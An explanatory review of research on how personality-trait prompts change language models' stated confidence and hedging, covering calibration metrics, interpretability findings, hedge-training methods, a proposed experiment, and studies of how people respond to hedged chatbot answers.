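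High conscientiousness tended to raise confidence whether or not the model was right. In Llama 3 70B on TREC 2020, confidence rose from 94.6% to 96.7% on right answers and from 73.4% to 80.0% on wrong ones. Because it rose more on wrong answers, a user would find them harder to spot.

Research on people suggests that extraversion should cause overconfidence, but only Llama 3 70B clearly showed this pattern. With the longer prompt, high extraversion lowered GPT-4o-mini's confidence on TREC 2020 by about ten points for both right and wrong answers.

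Some traits also changed the accuracy of the grades, which the paper measures with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when a model agrees with people no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Low agreeableness raised kappa in all 24 comparisons, perhaps because a more critical model grades borderline passages less generously. The traits that reduced confidence had smaller effects on kappa in GPT-4o. Its kappa on TREC 2020 went from 0.364 to 0.377 with high neuroticism and to 0.349 with low conscientiousness. These changes in accuracy are unlikely to explain much of the drop in its confidence.

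### How much of the doubt the prompts requested

Since the neuroticism prompt includes instructions to voice doubts, a lower number from the "neurotic" model may just be the model doing as instructed.

*SteerConf* (2025) obtains confidence ratings with five prompts, ranging from very cautious to very confident, that directly instruct the model how to rate its confidence and don't mention personality. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reprints their wording. The "very cautious" prompt includes an instruction to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers". Under the milder "cautious" prompt, the model only has to avoid "giving a wrong answer with high confidence", so it should doubt only the answers that are likely to be wrong. The neuroticism prompt is closer to the "very cautious" one, since nothing in it links the doubts to likely mistakes.

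Instructions in the prompts can't explain every change in confidence. The prompt for low conscientiousness describes a relaxed person who procrastinates and forgets tasks, and it doesn't mention doubt or confidence. The model may infer from the trait that such a person's work is unreliable, but then it isn't following an instruction. The prompt for high extraversion describes someone who speaks "with enthusiasm and confidence", yet it made GPT-4o-mini less confident. The low-conscientiousness result is therefore better evidence of a trait effect than the neuroticism result, even where it is smaller.

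Playing a character may also change confidence, whatever the character's traits. In GPT-4o-mini with the longer prompt, nine of the ten trait prompts lowered confidence in wrong answers on LLMJudge, including the one for low neuroticism. The default had no character, so comparisons with it cannot separate the effect of a trait from the effect of having a character.

Chance differences in wording are a smaller concern, because *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence stayed fairly stable when researchers only reworded the request, although less so in models with up to 32 billion parameters. But Chen and colleagues wrote only one prompt for each end of each trait, so they can't separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the particular details in its description.

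A better experiment would compare four prompts: the full neuroticism prompt, the same prompt without the instructions to express doubt, a plain instruction to be cautious, and a description of a person with average traits. If only the full prompt and the plain instruction lowered confidence, the trait itself would have added nothing.

### Whether the doubt fell on wrong answers

HMR can't settle this, as the result for GPT-4o on TREC 2020 shows. High neuroticism raised HMR from 0.206 to 0.360. Subtracting 10.7 points from every one of the default's ratings would give the same average on wrong answers as the neurotic version (77.8%) and an average of 86.7% on right ones. HMR would then be:

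> 2 × 0.222 × 0.867 / (0.222 + 0.867) = 0.353

Blanket doubt would thus have produced nearly the whole improvement.

The gap between average confidence on right and wrong answers is more informative, because lowering every rating by the same amount would not change it. For GPT-4o on TREC 2020, high neuroticism increased the gap from 8.9 points to 16.7, with confidence falling by 2.9 points on right answers and 10.7 on wrong ones. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, high neuroticism increased the gap in 14 of 15 comparisons. Low conscientiousness did so in 21 of 24 comparisons across all five models. These results suggest that the prompts did more than lower all ratings equally.

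But they do not show better discrimination. Suppose the default model gives 98% when it is fairly sure and 90% when it is less sure, and the neurotic version gives 95% and 75% for the same passages. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers would grow, but the order of the ratings would stay the same, and so would AUROC. A user who already knew that the default model gives 90% when it is less sure would learn nothing more from the neurotic version's ratings.

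Confidence may also depend on the grade the model gives. People had graded 72% of the TREC 2020 passages as irrelevant. If models are more often right about these passages, and a neurotic model becomes less sure whenever it gives a middling grade, then the grades it becomes less sure of will mostly be wrong ones. A user could get the same information from the grade itself.

By default, Llama 3 8B was much more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. This small model may have confused its confidence with the passage's relevance, and so given low confidence ratings to passages it had correctly graded 0. High neuroticism almost removed the difference on TREC 2020, but only by reducing average confidence to below 30% on both right and wrong answers. The resulting ratings were less misleading, but they still didn't help identify errors.

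The clearest evidence that HMR can mislead comes from GPT-4o-mini with the short prompt on LLMJudge. High neuroticism lowered the model's stated confidence from 86.7% to 37.5% on right answers and from 76.0% to 55.9% on wrong ones. Its stated confidence was then higher on wrong answers than on right ones, yet HMR rose from 0.376 to 0.406. The same model and prompt showed no such reversal on the other two collections, so something may have gone wrong in this run. Even so, a researcher who looked only at HMR would have counted the result as an improvement.

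Answering this properly would require measuring AUROC on a shared set of grades. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar test for future work, in which the neurotic or careless version rates decisions made by other versions, including the default.

### What the combined classifier shows

The strongest evidence that these ratings contain information comes from the paper's second experiment. For each of 4,304 passages from TREC 2021, Chen and colleagues collected a grade and a confidence rating from each of the eleven conditions, or 22 numbers in total. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the human grade from these numbers. They trained it on 10% of the passages and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits.

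For GPT-4o-mini with the short prompt, the classifier reached a kappa of 0.364, compared with 0.311 for the best single condition. Removing the confidence ratings and keeping only the grades lowered kappa from 0.364 to 0.321 for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.267 to 0.224 for Llama 3 8B, and from 0.376 to 0.363 for DeepSeek-V3. The ratings were therefore not pure noise, since they added information that the grades lacked.

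This is weak evidence about neuroticism or any other single trait, because the useful ratings might all have come from the default condition. The information might also come from combining the ratings, for example in passages where a careless version of the model and a conscientious one differ sharply in confidence. *SteerConf* similarly combines the average confidence across its prompts with the consistency of the answers and ratings.

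A classifier can also use confidence ratings that would mislead a person. If a model is usually more confident when it is wrong, as Llama 3 8B was, the classifier can learn from the labelled passages to treat high confidence as a sign of error. A user who sees "90% sure" doesn't have those labels to learn from.

The comparison with the best single condition also favors the classifier, because the classifier learned from about 430 human grades and the single models learned from none. A fairer test would train one classifier on the default's grade and rating, and another on those from eleven reworded versions of the default prompt. If the classifier trained on eleven personalities outperformed the one trained on eleven rewordings, variety in personality would explain some of the improvement.

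### Expert and layman roles

A role can imply how much someone knows, so assigning roles is a simpler way to test whether a model's stated confidence follows the character or the model's actual performance. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer science questions as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The questions came in sets of ten and ranged from high-school to expert level. For each set, the model estimated how many it would get right and answered the questions in a separate step.

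The researchers adapted a measure that Moore and Healy had used for people, called overplacement:

> overplacement = (confidence − accuracy in the role) − (confidence − accuracy as itself)

Suppose a model answers five of ten questions correctly both as itself and as an expert, but expects six correct answers as itself and eight as an expert. Its overplacement is (8 − 5) − (6 − 5) = 2 questions.

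All three models had clearly positive scores as experts and negative scores as laymen, while their accuracy stayed about the same. The role changed the models' estimates of their own performance, as one would expect if those estimates describe the character. An expert should know more than a layman, but the model's knowledge is the same in both roles.

Xu and colleagues also assigned the models roles defined by race, gender and age. Llama and Claude became underconfident in every demographic role, while GPT-4o's estimates stayed fairly balanced. This supports the suspicion that adopting a human character can lower confidence whatever the character's traits, at least in some models. The results for particular groups are less dependable, since the paper's list of contributions describes the Asian role as more confident than others, but its conclusion lists it among the roles that made most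 models underconfident.

These roles differ from personality traits because "layman" directly implies less knowledge, while "neurotic" does not. The study also collected confidence estimates before the answer, while Chen and colleagues collected them afterwards. It shows that playing a character can change a model's stated confidence without a matching change in accuracy, but it does not show that neuroticism has this effect.

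### Asking for confidence before the answer

Xu and colleagues call their method Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. They suspected that producing an answer leads a model to fall back on a standard high rating, and that a separate request would make it pay more attention to difficulty. Averaged over nine combinations of subject and level, ECE fell in all three models compared with asking for an answer and a rating together:

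| Model | Answer and rating together | Answer-free |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 13.2 |

The values are in percentage points and are averages of the paper's individual results. The paper's own column of averages appears to swap GPT-4o and Claude, so the 58% reduction it reports for GPT-4o is Claude's, and GPT-4o's is about 43%.

Much of the gain came from lower confidence overall. On college biology, where Llama 3 70B got 90% of the questions right, the method raised the model's ECE from 1.4 to 17.1. Only GPT-4o's confidence became noticeably more responsive to difficulty.

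A smaller test used open-ended factual questions from SimpleQA, a hard question set. GPT-4o's average confidence was 87% with the usual method and 25% with the new one, while its accuracy was 31% and 36%. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore shrank from 56 points to 11, which is a very large improvement. The paper reports an ECE of 6 for the new method, but ECE can't be smaller than that 11-point gap.

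The method would be a useful addition to trait experiments, because a neurotic model could not react to the particular answer it had just given. But it produces one estimate for ten questions, so it doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

### How a prompt could change confidence without changing correctness

Research on how models work internally helps explain why a model's confidence may not match its accuracy. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked whether a model computes its confidence only when asked for it or has already formed an estimate by then. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, whose confidence ratings distinguished correct from incorrect answers to trivia questions moderately well (AUROC 0.71).

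Their results support the second view. The model gathers information from the words of its answer and stores an estimate at the first token after it. When it is then asked for a rating, it retrieves the estimate and turns it into words or a number. Steering the activations at the storage point raised or lowered the rating. This effect peaked in earlier layers than the effect of steering just before the rating.

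The researchers also copied the activations at the storage point from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The confidence rating fell, although the high-confidence question and its answer were unchanged. Copying from another high-confidence question had no comparable effect, so the activations carried information about confidence and not just about the content of the answer.

A trait prompt might change the model's stored estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, for example by making the model look harder for flaws. Or it might leave that estimate alone and change only the number the model reports, as a nervous person might say "70%" where a calm one would say "90%". Only a change to the estimate could easily add information about which answers are wrong.

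Kumaran and colleagues didn't use trait prompts, but their method could show whether such a prompt changes a model's confidence estimate or how the model reports it. A researcher could copy the stored activations from a default run into a run with a neurotic-trait prompt, using the same question and answer. If the confidence rating returned to normal, the prompt had changed the estimate, and if it stayed low, the prompt had changed the reporting.

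Findings from two papers make a change in reporting plausible. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the activation directions for accuracy and stated confidence in Qwen2.5 7B were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. A prompt that pushed activations along the confidence direction would therefore barely move them along the accuracy direction. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), which includes steering experiments on Gemma 4 31B, concludes that the confidence a model reports is more closely related to its commitment to an answer than to whether the answer is correct.

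Models also often report confidence on the wrong scale, so the numbers don match their accuracy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence. A simple correction, fitted on separate questions and designed to keep the ratings in order, reduced it to between 0.005 and 0.032. A trait prompt should therefore have to lower ECE more than this correction does, since the correction doesn't require giving the model a personality.

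Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of two 3-billion-parameter models that inflate confidence. They compared the model's activations when it rated its own wrong answer with its activations when they had replaced that answer with the right one. They traced the difference to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Replacing the output of ten components with a fixed average reduced Llama 3.2 3B's ECE on one set of questions from 0.570 to 0.018, and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161.

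Nearly all of that improvement came from lower confidence in general, and very little from better separation of right answers from wrong ones. An average excess of confidence over accuracy of 0.57 contributes at least 0.57², or about 0.32, to the Brier score, and the whole improvement was 0.33. Llama was wrong so often on these questions that almost any large reduction in confidence would have improved its score.

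Training on whether answers are correct can change confidence more selectively than a trait prompt. After such training, Llama 3 8B gave low confidence to many errors it had previously rated with high confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) attributes this to a closer link between the model's internal signals and its confidence rating, rather than to a uniform drop in confidence. A trait prompt gives the model no information about its past errors, so the model has less information for judging which answers are likely to be wrong.

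A model's confidence rating can also stay the same when its other expressions of doubt change. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3 4B short puzzles in which the facts sometimes left the answer open. They identified 20 internal features that drive expressions of uncertainty and tripled their strength in cases where the model had been wrongly certain. This corrected about 94% of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 cases in which the model should have said "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 errors on a confidence scale from 1 to 5. The model almost always chose 5, and the features were too weak to change that. If other models behave this way, a neuroticism prompt could add words like "might" to an answer without changing the confidence rating.

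### Newer models

Chen and colleagues tested five models, all from 2024, and no replication on models released in 2026 appears to have been published. The nearest recent work on traits, *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), steers conscientiousness and reports a slightly better score for "confidence regulation". That score measures a social skill in a behavioural test and is not a rating of the model's own answers.

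A replication could easily give different results, because newer models may be better calibrated to begin with. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (September 2026) tested a DeepSeek model and a Sonnet model on 99 trivia questions without any trait prompt. ECE was 0.03 for DeepSeek and 0.05 for Sonnet, and AUROC was 0.96 and 0.94. DeepSeek got only nine questions wrong, so its AUROC is based on very few errors, and trivia answers are much easier to mark than the relevance of a search result. Still, the neuroticism prompt that made GPT-4o less overconfident could make such a well-calibrated model underconfident.

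## Hedges and warnings in written answers

Most people judge how sure a chatbot is from its wording rather than asking it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Mazzaccara and colleagues found in Qwen3 4B that the rating and the wording can change separately, so researchers have to count the hedges and warnings in the text to find out how a trait affects ordinary answers.

### Counts from a coding agent

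*Personality-Driven AI Agents* (Garg, M and DeLaPena, 2026) reports such counts for a coding agent, a program that edits software in conversation with its user. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Fourteen developers used it to make code easier to read without changing what the code does, and each tried the default version and two others. The "Cautious Guardian" was very high in conscientiousness, fairly high in neuroticism, and low in openness and extraversion. The "Decision Builder" was fairly high in openness and extraversion and low in neuroticism. A researcher then counted five kinds of behaviour in the transcripts.

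| Average count | Default | Cautious Guardian | Decision Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions of uncertainty | 3.07 | 6.79 | 2.71 |
| Statements about risk | 2.21 | 5.64 | 2.71 |
| Validation steps | 3.00 | 5.00 | 2.86 |
| Questions to the user | 1.93 | 3.36 | 1.71 |
| Alternatives proposed | 2.21 | 1.07 | 2.64 |

The Guardian expressed uncertainty and mentioned risks more than twice as often as the default, but its instructions explicitly required this. Along with the trait scores, the agent received a file of detailed directions. The Guardian's file included "Use cautious language and hedging", while the Builder's included "confident language with minimal hedging".

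The other counts match the files just as closely. The Guardian's file called for one approach and four or five validation steps, and the agent averaged 1.07 approaches and 5.00 validation steps. Where the trait and the instructions conflicted, the agents followed the instructions. Garg and colleagues treat questions as a sign of extraversion, yet the reserved Guardian asked the most, because its file included an instruction to ask clarifying questions. The calm Builder mentioned risks slightly more often than the default, probably because its file included an instruction to identify the main ones. The counts therefore show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could follow instructions about hedging, but they don't show that neuroticism produces hedges.

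The study also can't show whether the extra doubt was useful. All 42 sessions ended with code that passed its tests, so there were no failures to compare the hedges against. The counts aren't adjusted for length, and a reply with five validation steps has more room for hedges than a reply with three.

Counting hedges and risk statements separately was a good choice because the Builder expressed a little less uncertainty than the default and mentioned a few more risks. A combined count would have risen from 5.28 to 5.42 and hidden both changes.

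None of this isolates the effect of neuroticism on warnings, because the Guardian differed from the default in several traits. Chen, Fitz, Han, Ibrahim and their colleagues did not count warnings in their experiments on traits. Refusal rates can't replace those counts, because a model that refuses gives no answer that could include a warning.

### Caution as a dimension of its own

The Big Five describe people, and in a language model caution about facts may not be part of neuroticism. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues also searched for traits native to models. They ran 2,500 conversations of 15 turns with Llama 3.1 8B, in which a simulated user played one of 25 character types in one of 100 scenarios. After each conversation, the model answered a 72-item questionnaire with two possible answers per item.

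They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of answers that tend to vary together across conversations. They named the four resulting groups Tone, Initiative, Didacticism (a tendency to teach) and Epistemic Caution ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). Answers within each group were fairly consistent, with coefficients of 0.72 to 0.87, but the groups only partly reappeared in other models.

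If caution is a separate factor, a developer might be able to increase it without making the model sound anxious. The evidence is still weak, because it comes from forced choices on a questionnaire. A conversation that scores high on Epistemic Caution does not necessarily contain more hedges.

Baines and colleagues then trained two adapters for Initiative, the factor that explained the most variation. One amplified it and the other, less successfully, suppressed it. Both lowered Epistemic Caution. Something the adapters shared is a likelier cause than initiative itself, because suppressing initiative should have raised caution if amplifying it simply lowered caution. The training procedure is the obvious candidate, since even the neutral adapter changed how often Llama apologised. Alternatively, caution may peak at the model's usual level of initiative and fall when initiative is raised or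 lowered. Scoring a neutral adapter for Epistemic Caution would help to separate these explanations.

Fine-tuning a model to be anxious could make it less careful about facts, even if the anxiety itself is not the cause.

### How models hedge by default

A model already hedges in its own way before a trait changes its wording. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured how well this default wording matches accuracy. They asked models factual questions, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an added instruction to hedge when uncertain. A small model trained on human ratings converted the wording of each answer into a confidence score. The table shows some results on SimpleQA, the hard question set.

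| Model | AUROC, default | AUROC, told to hedge | ECE, default | ECE, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

By default, the wording of GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama 4 gave readers almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5 mini did better, but its hedges may have little to do with this. The AUROC figures count "I don't know" as zero confidence, so a model can score well by declining the questions it would get wrong. On an easier set of questions, GPT-5 mini's default AUROC was only 0.54.

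The added instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal but GPT-5 hardly at all. GPT-5's numerical confidence ratings did carry some information about its likely errors (AUROC 0.72). Claude Sonnet 4's ratings were no better than chance (0.49), but its wording with the instruction was the most informative in the table. A study that collects only ratings could therefore overestimate or underestimate how informative a model's hedges are.

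Some of the mismatch may arise when a model chooses its words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested this step alone by supplying the probabilities. They gave nine models simulated predictions of events such as a flood or a severe drug reaction. Each prediction consisted of 100 probability estimates. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was.

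The models generally picked the same phrase when given the same input again. But they were poorly calibrated, meaning that their choices contradicted one another, for example by describing one event as "likely" and a more probable one as "unlikely". Supplying the exact summary figures did not solve the problem. The nine models included GPT-5.4, but six had only 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The models did much worse at describing certainty than likelihood, though the test may exaggerate the difference. Even in the least certain predictions, the estimates had a standard deviation of no more than about 0.07. A model could reasonably call nearly all the predictions "highly certain", but the scoring penalises models that leave some phrases unused.

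Default wording also depends on the situation. The domain alone could change the models' calibration. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to put a probability into words when the scenario was severe or the user's language was anxious. A frightened user asking about an overdose may therefore get a different kind of answer from a calm user, even if the model has not been assigned a trait.

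Asking a model when it hedges is an unreliable way to find out. In one experiment from *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for topics on which GPT-4o mini answers without any of a list of hedging words. Relying on the model's own account produced an average of 7.5 claims per run, of which only 0.85 held up in tests with new questions. An automated investigator that studied the model's answers over several rounds also averaged 7.5 claims, of which 6.2 held up.

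### Training hedges to follow the model's own disagreement

Rather than give a model an anxious character, a developer can train it to hedge when its own answers conflict. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call their version of this Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It relies on the fact that a model often gives different answers when someone asks it the same question several times. They build the training data in five steps:

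1. The model answers a question ten times with ordinary random sampling.
2. A program splits each answer into separate claims. (The answers in this study were so short that nearly all contained a single claim, so the researchers skipped this step.)
3. For each claim, another model checks how many of the other nine answers contradict it. The confidence C is the share that do not.
4. A table based on human interpretations of probability words supplies a hedge for that level of confidence, such as "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 and "certain" for anything above 0.90.
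5. A language model works the hedge into the sentence, and the claims go back together to form the new answer.

Suppose that seven of the ten answers name Woody Allen as the director of a film and the other three each name someone else. Every Woody Allen answer conflicts with three of the other nine, so its confidence is:

> C = 1 − 3/9 = 0.67

The training example would then read "It is likely that Woody Allen directed the film". Each of the other three names conflicts with all nine remaining answers, so C is 0 and the hedge is "impossible". Nobody has to mark the answers as right or wrong. All ten stay in the training data, which teaches the model to keep giving them in roughly the same proportions.

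Eikema and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 5,654 questions. To score the results, they compared C with D, a number from 0 to 1 for how certain the wording sounds:

> faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

They sorted the answers into ten bins by C, averaged the scores in each bin, and averaged across the bins. For OLMo2 13B, training raised this average from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking the original model to express its uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. The trained model did almost as well on two other sets of questions (0.76 and 0.77), and a different list of hedges worked equally well. Accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points.

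### Why blanket doubt can look faithful

Eikema and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. That is true of a model that always sounds certain, but not of one that always sounds half sure. If C is spread evenly over the ten bins, the two score:

> always certain (D = 1): 1 − average of |1 − C| = 0.50
>
> always half sure (D = 0.5): 1 − average of |0.5 − C| = 0.75

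A neurotic model that wrote "possibly" in every answer could therefore score nearly as well as the trained one, even though its hedges would carry no information. HMR, the measure Chen and colleagues used for confidence ratings, has the same problem.

The paper lists how often the trained OLMo2 13B used each hedge, and "possible" accounts for only 7% of its answers. If the model had distributed the same hedges at random, it would have scored about 0.63 under the same assumption about C. Its actual score was 0.78, so its hedges do follow its disagreement. Researchers could apply the same check to a neurotic model by shuffling its hedges among its answers and recalculating the score. If the score barely changed, the hedges would express only blanket doubt.

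A faithfully worded answer can still be unhelpful. The trained model used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its answers, including "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." This wording fits a model that gets fewer than a quarter of these questions right, but a user who asked who directed the film learns only the name of someone who probably didn't. "I don't know" would be clearer. The training also made about a tenth of the answers less faithful than the original model's. Faithfulness fell most where the model's samples agreed and it hedged anyway.

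Disagreement between repeated answers is also an imperfect guide to error. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will learn to express certainty in it. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge this, and their score doesn't test whether hedges fall on wrong answers. Tao and colleagues provide some evidence that they would. On SimpleQA, a measure of this disagreement had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.82, depending on the model, which is much better than most default wording.

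Tao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to hedge according to this measure. The AUROC of its wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of questions and from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA. Other models wrote the training sentences, which all stated the correct answer except for refusals, so Qwen3 was often learning to hedge answers it might never have given. Training on the model's own answers, as in Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, avoids this mismatch.

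In both kinds of training, the hedge on each question reflects how much the model's own answers to it differ. An instruction to be neurotic, by contrast, is the same for every question, so it can produce well-placed hedges only if the model already connects an anxious manner with its own internal signs of doubt. Chen and colleagues' results don't settle whether models make this connection.

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning does nothing for warnings, because a claim on which all ten answers agree can still need one.

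### An experiment that would settle the question

A conclusive experiment would vary the trait, the difficulty of the question and the real risk independently. The questions could fall into four groups:

| Question | Example | Hedge needed | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, harmless | Are paracetamol and acetaminophen the same drug? | No | No |
| Hard, harmless | In which year did a particular brand of paracetamol first go on sale? | Yes | No |
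| Easy, risky | Can I take paracetamol with a cold remedy that already contains it? | No | Yes |
| Hard, risky | Does a rarely prescribed drug change the safe dose of paracetamol? | Yes | Yes |

The hard questions should be hard for the model being tested, so the researchers would first check how often its default version gets each question right. The user's messages should all be equally calm, because an anxious tone could change the answers.

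The default version would first answer each question in one sentence, and every version would then write a full reply around that sentence. All versions would be right and wrong on the same questions, so differences in accuracy could not explain differences in wording. A model may treat a supplied answer differently from its own, so a second run should let each version answer freely.

The experiment needs at least four versions of the model, each prompt among them in several wordings:

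- The default, with no added instruction.
- A neutral character with average levels of all five traits.
- A highly neurotic character, described without any mention of doubt, confidence or risk.
- The default with a plain instruction to hedge when unsure and to warn when there is a real danger.

For a fine-tuned trait, a neutral adapter would replace the neutral character. Raters who don't know which version wrote a reply would then count hedges and warnings separately, leaving out remarks such as "I'm terribly anxious about this", which are neither. The researchers should report the counts per reply and per hundred words, so that longer replies don't look more cautious just because of their length.

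The main result for hedges would be a difference between two differences:

> (hard − easy, neurotic) − (hard − easy, neutral)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the neutral character uses 0.4 hedges per reply on easy questions and 1.2 on hard ones, a difference of 0.8. If the neurotic character uses 1.4 and 2.2, the result is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and the trait has added one hedge per reply on both kinds of question. If it instead uses 0.5 and 2.2, the result is 1.7 − 0.8 = 0.9, and nearly all the extra hedges fall on hard questions. Both cases give the same figures on hard questions, so an experiment without easy ones could not distinguish them. The same calculation works for warnings, with risky and harmless questions in place of hard and easy ones.

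The easy but risky questions need separate analysis because extra hedges there could do harm. "It might perhaps be better not to take both" sounds more cautious than the clear advice "Don't take both", but it is weaker. A neurotic version of the model could give more warnings than the default but word each one less forcefully.

For a developer, the most useful comparison is between the neurotic character and the plain instruction. If the instruction made a model hedge mainly on hard questions and warn mainly on risky ones, while the neurotic character made it do both everywhere, a developer would have no reason to use the trait to make a chatbot more careful. The trait would be useful if the character led to better-placed hedges and warnings, as it might in a model like GPT-5 that barely responded to an instruction to hedge.

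## How readers respond to hedged answers

Even when a chatbot hedges its wrong answers and not its right ones, the hedges make a difference only if the user notices them, understands how much doubt they express, and acts differently, for example by reading the label on a cold remedy. The experiments below, all with human participants, show how these steps can fail. None of them varied the model's personality traits, so they show how people respond to doubt in general rather than to a neurotic chatbot.

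### What a misplaced hedge costs

The clearest measurements come from *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), a study of doubt about what a description refers to. In the study, a person and an AI solve a puzzle together. The person sees a target pattern of four pieces. The AI sees 24 similar-looking pieces but not the pattern. The person describes a piece, for example as "the pink spiral", and the AI chooses one and places it. A vague description can fit several pieces, and the person can't see which one the AI chose.

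The researchers showed recordings of such exchanges with GPT-4.1 to 210 adults in the UK. Participants took the person's role and decided whether to accept each placement, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more precise instruction. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups and showed each group different information about the placements.

| What the group saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
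|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on wrong placements only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges where GPT-4.1 was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

When people saw only the original message, they couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. A precise description helped significantly, because they could compare it with what they had asked for.

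For the third group, the researchers used the known answers to hedge about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. People accepted the hedged placements 34% of the time, compared with 59% when people saw the description alone, a statistically significant difference. They accepted right placements 74% of the time, compared with 79%, which was not a significant difference.

A real chatbot has no record of which of its answers are wrong, so for the fourth group the researchers asked GPT-4.1 how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its probabilities were widely spread. Of the 42 hedges, 29 were on wrong placements, a precision of 69%. Acceptance of those 29 placements fell from 57% to 41%, but the difference was not significant. Acceptance of the 13 hedged placements that were right fell from 87% to 49%.

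This last drop is the clearest available measure of the harm done by a misplaced hedge, but it is only descriptive, because Poelitz and colleagues did not test it separately. The drop of 18.4 percentage points across all right placements was not significant (p = 0.09). The evidence is firmer for the comparison between the two groups that saw hedges. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong placements was significantly smaller, by 27.3 points, when the model's own uncertainty determined the hedges.

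The cost and the benefit can be put on the same scale by multiplying the number of hedged placements by the change in acceptance:

> extra wrong placements rejected: 29 × 0.158 = 4.6
>
> extra right placements rejected: 13 × 0.37 = 4.8

A person who judged all 42 would therefore reject about five more errors and about five more correct moves. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to accept an error than to reject a correct move.

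The hedges had a precision of 69%, but hedges placed at random would have fallen on errors about 64% of the time, because the AI got only about 36% of the placements right. On these placements, the probability that GPT-4.1 gave to its chosen piece didn't separate right from wrong (AUROC 0.50). The fourth group therefore comes close to a test of random hedging, which is what a neuroticism prompt would produce if it added doubt without regard to likely errors.

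Newer models would probably do somewhat better, but not well. Across a larger set of recorded turns, when GPT-5.5 saw the pieces as images, the spread of its probabilities predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.66. If it had hedged whenever the spread was at or above its median, it would have hedged on 68% of its errors but also on 41% of its correct placements.

Participants judged recordings, so their decisions had no effect on the puzzle. People working with a live AI might ask more questions or lose patience with the hedges sooner.

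### How readers interpret a hedge

An earlier experiment shows that people treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people in the United States difficult questions about capital cities. Participants saw only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time and on hedged ones about 10% of the time. They relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is", as often as on confident ones. If a chatbot hedges only some of its doubtful answers, users may therefore trust the rest too much.

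The same hedge can also have less effect on readers in another language. For a later study, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language, again with only the opening of each answer.

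Participants relied on confident openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied more on hedged openings in Japanese than in English, while hedges in French and German had about the same effect as English ones. Since the same people answered in both languages, differences between individuals can't explain the result. A likely reason is that Japanese speakers routinely use phrases like "I think" and "maybe", so the phrases signal less doubt.

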